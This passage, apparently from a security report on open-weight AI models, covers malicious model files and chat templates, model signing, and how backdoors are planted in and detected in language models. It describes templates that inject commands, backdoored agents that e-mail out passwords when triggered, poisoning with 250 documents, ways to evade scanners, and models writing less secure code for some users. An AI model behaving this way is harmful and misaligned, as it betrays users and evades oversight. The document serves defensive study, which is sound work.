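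Researchers could get better evidence by measuring how quickly attackers exploit flaws after disclosure, and how quickly users install fixes, before and after each major open release. If attacks speed up more than fixes do, the release has helped attackers. Investigators would also need to record which models attackers used whenever they can find out. Researchers could also give some small security teams an open model and others vetted access to a closed one, then compare how many flaws each group fixes. If vetted access works as well, helping defenders is a weak reason for open release.

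Biology has no equivalent of a software update, and Amodei worries that a defence would come years after an attack. Most people who develop vaccines also work for institutions that a company with closed models could identify and approve, so they need open weights less than the millions of people who maintain software do.

Whether models would help attackers much is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack beyond what the internet already provides. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies are now far out of date, but newer models' high scores on written tests do not establish how much they would help an attacker either.

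A trial in a real laboratory would be more informative. Researchers could ask novices to carry out harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a pathogen. One group would use the new model with its refusals removed, and the other would use the internet and the open models already available. The difference between the groups' success rates would measure the marginal risk, at least for those tasks. Such trials would have to be large. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second succeeded, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Governments or large companies could pay for this a few times a year, for the most capable models, but freelance creators couldn't afford it.

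Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether biology favours attackers, but testing a model can measure only how much it helps an attacker. To estimate the damage, governments would also need to know how reliably companies that make DNA to order refuse dangerous requests, how soon doctors would notice an outbreak, and how quickly factories could produce a vaccine.

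## Checking model files for malware and proof of origin

A model that gives attackers no new abilities can still carry malware that takes over the computer of someone who downloads it. Malware is the easiest danger to check for, but scanners miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones. Scans also cannot establish who made a file, which requires separate proof of origin.

### How a model file can do harm

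A pickle file, the older format that can carry malicious code, is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever a programmer saved. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions fetch functions from other software on the computer, and others run them. Ordinary model files use them to rebuild tables of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run almost any command when someone loads it, before the model is used.

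Hugging Face developed safetensors, a numbers-only file format, to prevent malicious code from running when a model file is loaded. Each file lists the model's tensors (tables of weights) and where each one starts and ends, and the loading program only copies the numbers into memory.

A model repository can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format. The security company Checkmarx advises using formats like safetensors and also reading any code that comes with the model. Some models need their own Python code to work, and loading software usually has a setting that blocks this code unless the user allows it. In August 2026, researchers at Zafran Labs described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, that let code run without the user's permission. According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute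 Arbitrary Code* (2026), the library downloaded a model in two steps and checked for code only during the first. Its maintainers had fixed the flaws in May, but the fix protects only people who install the new version.

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use another format, GGUF, which keeps the weights and settings together in one file. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the file begins with a description of its contents, and that programs read only the parts listed there. If someone attaches a whole program to the end, the model loads and behaves as before. The hidden program does nothing until something else copies it out and starts it. Safetensors does not have this weakness, because its loader rejects any file that the listed tensors do not fill exactly.

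A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that combines the whole conversation into the single text the model processes before each reply, with markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Most software for GGUF models runs the template in a restricted environment, where it cannot touch the rest of the computer. But the template can still add text to every conversation without the user seeing it. A malicious template might add an instruction to begin each answer with a command for the user to copy. If the model is an agent with permission to run commands, the instruction might be to run one directly. Models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

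Pillar Security (2025) warned about malicious templates in July 2025, when public platforms held more than 1.5 million GGUF files. It found that an attacker could make a hub's page show a clean template while the file people downloaded contained a different one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, did not consider this a vulnerability in their products and left users to vet models.

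### What the scanners look for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the owner changes something, and its *Malware Scanning* describes the warning visitors see if any file looks unsafe. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Such antivirus software does not catch malicious pickle files, so another scan reads the instructions in each pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would fetch. Functions that build tables of numbers are normal in a model, but the hub highlights suspicious ones, such as those that run system commands. Hugging Face admits that this is "not 100% foolproof" and tells users they are responsible for checking what they download.

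Outside companies also scan the hub. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most such warnings may be wrong. JFrog, another of Hugging Face's scanning partners, examined all the models that pickle scans had marked unsafe and found that more than 96% were false alarms. Many of these came from a single common function that looks up part of a program by name, which both attackers and ordinary image-recognition models use. More than 28,000 models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. People who see that many warnings soon ignore them. JFrog sells a competing scanner and so benefits from finding fault with the others, but its explanation is plausible.

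The same scanners also miss real threats. JFrog found a model marked safe that, when loaded, fetched a second, malicious model. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the security company Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to its own repository on the hub as a test, and no scanner detected it. The scanners search for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but Python offers many functions that nobody has thought to list. A list of permitted functions would be stricter, but Checkmarx doubts that anyone could write one that covers everything legitimate models need.

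Attackers can also avoid the formats that scanners concentrate on. In the autumn of 2026, the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both missed it because they check for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary Python code. It ran if the user had enabled the setting that allows it. Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

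Automation makes such returns easier. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model on 24 November. Fourteen seconds later, the malware ran on the agent's machine and posted the passwords of the agent's operator online. The agent returned after five hours with another fake, which had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog, which discovered the agent, found no sign of other victims.

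### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading that much over a one-gigabit connection would take nearly eight months, but a scanner can find a program attached to a GGUF file without downloading the weights. It reads the description at the beginning of the file, calculates where the weights should end, and compares that with the file's length. Malspark also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

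It found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two accounts had published them. One, Mir2k, offered two uncensored models that accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program attached that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency and let an attacker control the computer. Both models' chat templates were clean when the account uploaded them. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both, and from then on the models began every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user copied and ran it.

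Anyone who had checked only the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A scan result therefore applies only to the version scanned, and files need a new scan whenever they change. Hugging Face does this automatically, but rescanning helps only if the scanner can recognise the problem. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about the Mir2k files even after the change. People who had downloaded the models before the change had the hidden program on their computers, but not the template that would lead them to start it.

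The other account, timdedid, published three identical models for use with AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script. Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. The victim had to run a strange command or have given an agent permission to run commands. According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, when they had been downloaded 2,807 times. Faisal wrote a day earlier that a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

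The scan found five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, but this counts only what it could recognise, mainly harmful templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan would miss a repository like Pluto's fake Qwen2, which had nearly twelve times as many downloads as Malspark's five models together. It would also miss malware written into the least significant digits of the weights, which researchers showed to be possible in 2021, and backdoors learned in training.

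It would also miss pages that only lead people to malware hosted elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that, a few days after the scan, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face application pages and 201 model repositories that attackers had made to attract players of the game Roblox. The malware was on an outside website, so even a thorough scan of the hub's model files would not have found it.

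### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner would mostly flag harmless ones. If five of the 226,310 GGUF repositories were malicious, a scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would raise about 226 false alarms. Only about 2% of the 231 flagged repositories would be malicious. If a person needed half an hour to examine each one, the work would take about three working weeks.

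The same scanner would raise about 3,273 false alarms if Hugging Face ran it on every model repository. To produce no more false alarms than true ones among the GGUF files, it could wrongly flag only about one clean repository in 45,000. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how many malicious models exist. If Malspark missed nine out of ten and the true number is 50, a scanner that caught all 50 would flag 276 repositories, 18% of them correctly.

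How the hub handles alarms therefore matters as much as the scanner's accuracy. If the hub automatically deleted every flagged repository, it would remove about 45 harmless ones for each malicious one. If it only showed a warning, users would learn that the warning is nearly always wrong. The hub would do better to use the fast scan to choose files for closer examination. JFrog, for example, extracts the code from a suspicious file and works out what it would do, and says this eliminates 96% of the false alarms from pickle scans. If closer examination worked as well on the GGUF files, about nine false alarms would remain alongside the five true ones, and a person could check all fourteen in a day.

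### Signing a model

A malware scan cannot distinguish OpenAI's model from a careful imitation. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text, and added a script that installed password-stealing malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy.

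A digital signature lets people check where a model comes from without relying on its page. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Signing and checking a model involves five steps:

1. The creator obtains a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The creator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone.
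2. A program computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and puts the hashes in a list.
3. The program uses the private key to sign the list. The creator publishes the list and signature as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The downloader's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
5. It then uses the public key to check the signature.

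If anyone has changed a single weight, the hashes in step 4 will not match. An attacker could also replace the list of hashes, but could not sign the new list without the private key, so step 5 would fail. A valid signature therefore proves that the files are exactly the ones the key holder signed.

The downloader still has to know whose key was used to sign the model. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a service that connects signatures to people or organisations. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It records the certificate and signature in a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee signs something in its name. A hub could check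 models' signatures on upload and display the results.

A signature does not prove that a model is safe. Mir2k could have signed its models before and after it changed the templates, and both signatures would have been valid. A signature also does not show how the creator trained the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes signed records of a model's history, and Maruseac and colleagues want these to include the sources of the training data. Signing would stop others from altering the record later, but a dishonest creator can sign a false record.

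Models derived from other models are harder to verify. When Unsloth compresses a Qwen model, every weight file changes, so Alibaba's signature no longer matches. Unsloth can sign the new files and name the parent model, but the user must then trust Unsloth as well as Alibaba. If five different people modify a model in turn, the user has to trust all five, and some will not have signed anything.

Few developers seem to have adopted these measures. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of the 16 model families they examined in late 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the new standard, says Nvidia's model catalogue is among the first to adopt it.

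### Inferring ancestry and proving training

If a derivative's developer omits or misnames the parent model, a checker may be able to identify it from the weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain close to its parent's. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use weights to check whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct whole family trees of models.

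These tests work without help from the derivative's maker, so they are useful when the maker is anonymous or dishonest. For example, they can show that an unlabelled model comes from Kimi K3, so a checker would know to expect strong hacking abilities. They do not show what the maker changed or whether the change was harmful.

Comparing two models takes little compute, but the number of comparisons grows quickly across a whole hub. If Hugging Face compared each of about 6,500 new repositories a day with 1,000 popular parents, it would need 6.5 million comparisons a day. Existing methods also have trouble with merged models, which have several parents, and with distilled models, which may share no weights with the model they learned from. Someone can also alter the weights to hide a model's origin, which Casper and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

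Developers can make their models easier to recognise by adding a watermark, such as a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question. But they cannot rely on it, because compression, fine-tuning and merging can all make current watermarks undetectable. Hobbyists routinely use these methods to make derivatives, so a watermark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

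Proof of training is a more ambitious method, in which the developer uses cryptography to prove that the weights came from a particular training process, without having to publish the data. A developer might use it to prove that it had left certain virology papers out of the training data. This would be much better evidence than a signed statement, because the developer could not produce the proof if the claim were false.

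A proof of training would still be evidence about the process, not the result, because the model might have learned the same virology from papers outside the set. The method also takes far too much computation for a model with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data, and it works best for simple facts, such as whether the data included a particular document. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful for safety only in niche cases. A hobbyist's fine-tune should take much less computation to prove, but the proof would cover only the hobbyist's own step. Most of the model's history would remain unproved unless Alibaba had also proved how it trained the parent model.

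### The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Before testing what a model does, a company should use the model's signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

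The two companies reason that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at ordinary work. A company could test an altered copy on its usual tasks and not notice the change. In their words, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It therefore makes sense to check the signature first, since published test results for the original model may not apply to an altered copy. Tests are still needed because a harmful model can carry a genuine signature. Researchers at the company ProjectDiscovery, for example, hid a backdoor in a Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented chip, and they could have signed the result.

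Checks before installation cannot catch everything, so the guidance also advises companies to keep watching for changes to the repository a model came from and for newly discovered weaknesses. This advice fits the Mir2k case well. Because retraining a model is slow, the guidance recommends protections that a company can update quickly, such as filters and limits on access.

All this assumes a security team, which someone running a GGUF model at home does not have. A hub could do some of the work for everyone by checking signatures and displaying the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so Nvidia may soon be able to arrange this. The advice on unsigned models is fairly mild for freelancers, because it does not tell companies to reject them and a creator can sign a model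 with free software. But a cautious company may prefer a signed model from a creator it recognizes.

### Signing under a pseudonym

A freelance creator can sign models without giving a real name. The OpenSSF standard accepts a key pair that the creator has generated, without a certificate. The creator can post the public key on a profile page and sign every model with the private one. Users can then confirm that a new model comes from the same source as the ones they already use, without knowing who the creator is. An intruder who takes over the creator's hub account cannot sign a malicious update without also stealing the private key.

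Sigstore, which its developers recommend as the default, offers less privacy. It ties each signature to a login, and the example in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* checks a model against an e-mail address and a Google account. A creator can open an e-mail account under a pseudonym, so the public log need not contain a real name. But the log connects everything signed with that address, and the e-mail company may know or be able to find out who owns it. That is probably enough privacy for a hobbyist who does not want colleagues to know about a detective-fiction model, but perhaps not for someone hiding from a government that can demand the e-mail company's records. If hubs or companies accepted only Sigstore signatures, such a person would have to take that risk or stop publishing there.

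A pseudonymous signature is only as trustworthy as its owner's reputation. Mir2k was a new account, so users would have learned almost nothing from a signature made with its unfamiliar key. Even an old account is weak evidence, since most of the 175 accounts in the Roblox campaign dated from the previous year. A long record of models that other people have examined is harder to fake, but newcomers don't have one. If a trusted pseudonymous creator publishes something malicious, investigators can use the key to find the creator's other models but not to identify the person.

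## Checking weights for hidden behaviour

A model can come in a safe file format, with a valid signature from a well-known creator, and still contain a backdoor. The creator may have trained it in deliberately, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, which someone else planted to teach a model hidden behaviour. To detect a backdoor, a checker has to examine the weights or what the model does when it runs.

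### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

If a program contains a line that skips the password check for one user name, a reviewer who reads the whole program will come across it. A reviewer cannot check a model's weights this way, because each answer depends on a huge number of weights together, and most of them also help to produce unrelated answers. The reviewer therefore cannot pick out one weight and tell what it is for.

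Testing the model's behaviour does not help much either, because there are too many possible triggers. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10<sup>22</sup> such sequences. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about a million years to try them all.

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo tied to the length of the input rather than to a phrase. In one demonstration, when a conversation grew longer than 700 tokens, the model tried to e-mail the conversation's contents out in 75% of trials. Testers could find this backdoor only if they thought to hold long conversations with the model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can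 also be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

### How cheaply people can plant one

In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the blogger slabb puts the cost of planting it at under $50. The researchers then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents, as they describe in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. When the trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's passwords and keys to an outsider. The company named abliterated, or uncensored, models in the title because people who download weights edited by a stranger most often do so to get an uncensored model.

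AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that a researcher used this method to plant the same backdoor in five major open-weight models, with one small fine-tune for each. The trigger was a concept that the model had to infer from many small cues, so nobody could find it by searching for a suspicious word.

An attacker may need to change only a small part of a model. Some new models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens from the input. In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered only this memory and the weights that connect it to the rest of the model. They first tried this on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, trained to choose among five tools. With the trigger, the altered model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time, compared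 with 0.1% without it. It still chose correctly on 99.6% of ordinary inputs.

They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model whose memory table alone holds about 51 billion weights. They changed 0.019% of the model's weights. With the trigger, the altered versions complied with harmful requests 47.8% of the time on one standard test and 64% on another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and zero. This backdoor would add little danger, since anyone who wants answers to harmful requests can download an uncensored model. But a checker who compared only the main part of the model with the original would find no difference, so the comparison has to include the memory.

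An attacker can also plant a backdoor without access to the model, by putting poisoned documents on websites where developers collect training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for large models. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

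A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they still produced gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents, about as much text as three or four novels, made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. A hobbyist who collects fine-tuning data from the web could therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

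Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to steal passwords. The largest models now in use also have many times more than 13 billion weights. These studies show what attackers could do, but not how often they do it. The Manhattan Institute notes that there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would leave little evidence.

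### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

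The paper's first result concerns a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company builds in a check for a digital signature hidden in the small details of the application. A valid signature reverses the decision, and only the company has the private key needed to produce one. The bank therefore cannot find even one application on which the backdoored model and a model without the backdoor would give different decisions. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which much of the security of the internet also depends on. The method works for any classifier, but a bank that can look inside the model could notice the check.

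The second result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company trains the model exactly as it promised, except that it replaces the random numbers used in training with ones that look random but contain a pattern only it knows. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, in which fixed random waves transform the input before training begins. To detect that backdoor, the bank would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, where the bank would have to find a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

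Language models are very different from both. They have dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second result extends to other ways of training, so it does not establish that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in Qwen. If the assumptions are true, the second result does rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. The first result is easier to apply to language models because it does not depend on how the model works inside. It is also a reason to want the weights, since asking a model questions may never be enough to find a backdoor.

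The second result also limits what a cryptographic proof of training could establish. Even if a developer proved that it had used the promised data and method, the model could still have a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training. To rule this out, the proof would also have to cover where those numbers came from.

### Microsoft's scanner

Most attackers will probably use simpler methods, and these leave traces. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

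1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures what happens inside the model. When the string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes much more certain of what to write next, and gives answers that would otherwise be unlikely.
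4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any string changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the researchers tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model without training it, so checking many models is practical. The researchers tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase after the trigger, and found a working trigger in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

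Thirteen clean models are too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 32,000 false alarms if Hugging Face scanned its whole collection.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss triggers that developers have added to identify their own models. The company has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. The last step is also difficult because someone must choose which changes in the answers to measure. The researchers used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made financial advice slightly worse might escape both.

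Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), of Northeastern University in Boston, tested the scanner independently in *Localize-and-Detect*. They ran Microsoft's published program on four models with ordinary triggers, and it detected two. They also ran it on 18 models that they had poisoned in a different way, and it flagged none. These models inserted a particular name, for example, whenever someone asked for a certain kind of text, such as a short poem. Fragments of the planted text appeared in the scanner's first step for all 18, but the scanner is designed to find a trigger phrase, and these models had none.

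### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Sun and colleagues built their own detector for this kind of poisoning. It compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from on 141 kinds of task, and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects answers from both models and looks for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's.

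The researchers tested the detector on 216 poisoned models, half of them based on Llama and half on Qwen. It identified the right task in 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the misses were models in which the poisoning had barely worked. When the researchers specified which task to examine, the detector caught 46 of the 49 Qwen models that produced the planted text at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of nine clean Qwen models and none of eight clean Llama models. But it can only find poisoning in the tasks on its list, and it failed on most of the models when the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list.

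*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), from the University of Bonn, describes a method that doesn't need the suspect model's actual parent. The researchers train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns how the suspect handles ordinary questions but doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models thousands of new prompts and look for those on which their internal activity differs most.

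One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The gap between the two models was 204 standard deviations larger on such prompts than on harmless ones, and 7 to 10 larger for three other planted backdoors. The gap also grows somewhat on related subjects, so a checker may notice a suspicious topic without guessing the trigger. The method only ranks prompts, so a person has to decide whether the top ones reveal anything wrong. It also needs prompts reasonably close to the trigger, which the researchers had made sure to include in their collection.

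If the checker has the exact original model, comparing the weights directly is simpler. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor without training by changing fewer than ten neurons (small groups of weights that work as a unit) that the model rarely uses. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but they needed the original weights to do so reliably. Lazarus makes large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere.

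Comparing a model's weights directly with those of its parent is less useful when the attacker has fine-tuned the model, because the harmful changes are mixed with thousands of harmless ones. It is useless if the original developer planted the backdoor, since there is no clean version to compare against. The parent of an independent developer's model is usually available. If a hobbyist names the exact version of Qwen they fine-tuned to write detective fiction, other people can make the comparison. Publishing the few thousand passages used for training would help even more, because a person or another model could read them all.

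Other methods work only once the trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment at the French research institute Inria with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers, who already knew the triggers, separated the models' internal activity into distinct features and could tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simpler detectors that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. In tests, they gave a higher score to a misbehaving case than to a normal one more than 99% of the time. A company could use such a detector to monitor an agent at work, but the detector cannot establish that a model is safe before publication, because the trigger may not have appeared by then.

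### What a clean result is worth

Anyone who has a model's weights can run these scans, which is an advantage of open models. Microsoft's scanner does not work on a model available only through a company's service, so users of a closed model have to trust its developer, who may have collected poisoned documents without noticing. Openness also improves the scanners. Sun and colleagues discovered what Microsoft's scanner misses by planting backdoors in open models and running the scanner on them.

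The developer of a closed model could give outsiders some of this access without publishing the weights. The Northeastern detector needs only the answers from the original and fine-tuned models and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Looking inside the models did not improve its results. But the developer would have to agree to provide the answers and probabilities for both models, whereas anyone can test Qwen without permission.

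Open models also need more checking because they can go through long chains of modification, which Casper and colleagues warn about. A company that keeps its weights private only has to guard its own copies.

A clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor, but how much depends on which kinds of backdoor attackers use. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 36 in 41 of these, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases. A model that passes then has about a one in 8,200 chance of having a backdoor. If half of the attackers use a kind the scanner cannot detect, the chance is about one in 1,800.

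Attackers can also download a public scanner, run it on their own model and keep changing the model until it passes. It is unclear how well this would work. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to evade their method and found that hiding the backdoor also weakened it. Sun and colleagues had similar results with 12 models that expressed the planted content in varying words. However, an earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing escaped detection and still worked more than 60% of the time.

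A scan can also run too early to find a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes image-recognition models with a backdoor that does nothing until the user adapts the model to a new task. After that, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. Two of the six defences the researchers tried rated every poisoned model clean. A hub that checked only the original upload would miss the backdoor, so the user would have to scan the model again after adapting it.

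Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", so Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage a backdoor could do. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment and ask a person before doing anything with serious consequences. If ProjectDiscovery's agent had been unable to contact unknown servers, the backdoor could still have activated, but the passwords would not have left the computer. These precautions work whatever the trigger is, and a careful hobbyist can take most of them. They do not help when the answer itself is harmful, such as bad advice or insecure code that someone then uses.

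### Slanted answers and weaker code

Backdoors differ from political slant and from code that is less secure for some users mainly in how they arise, although people often discuss the three together when writing about Chinese models. Someone plants a backdoor on purpose, with a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. Slant can result from a deliberate policy, but a model can also pick it up from its training data without anyone intending it. Slant also tends to appear in response to ordinary words, such as a country's name, so testers can look for it by changing those words and comparing the answers.

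The clearest evidence concerns answers to political questions. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to the Manhattan Institute. This happened even in English, and it also happened with downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's online service was not the cause. When applied to a Qwen model, the Bonn method also ranked prompts on censored political subjects far higher than chance would, without any instruction to look for politics.

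Several tests have found that Chinese models write less secure code for certain users or when certain subjects are mentioned. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code after learning that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130%. In October, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported another test of Qwen3-Coder, in which code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable, and the model did systematically worse for an American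 organisation than for a Chinese one.

The 130% and 19% figures are not directly comparable, because the tests used different measures and users. But both tests found a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They do not establish that Alibaba intended the difference. A model might have learned from its training data to associate American defence work with hostility, which could affect how carefully it writes code. Testers could learn more by giving American models the same tasks for Chinese clients. If those models also wrote worse code for the Chinese clients, accidental learning would be more plausible.

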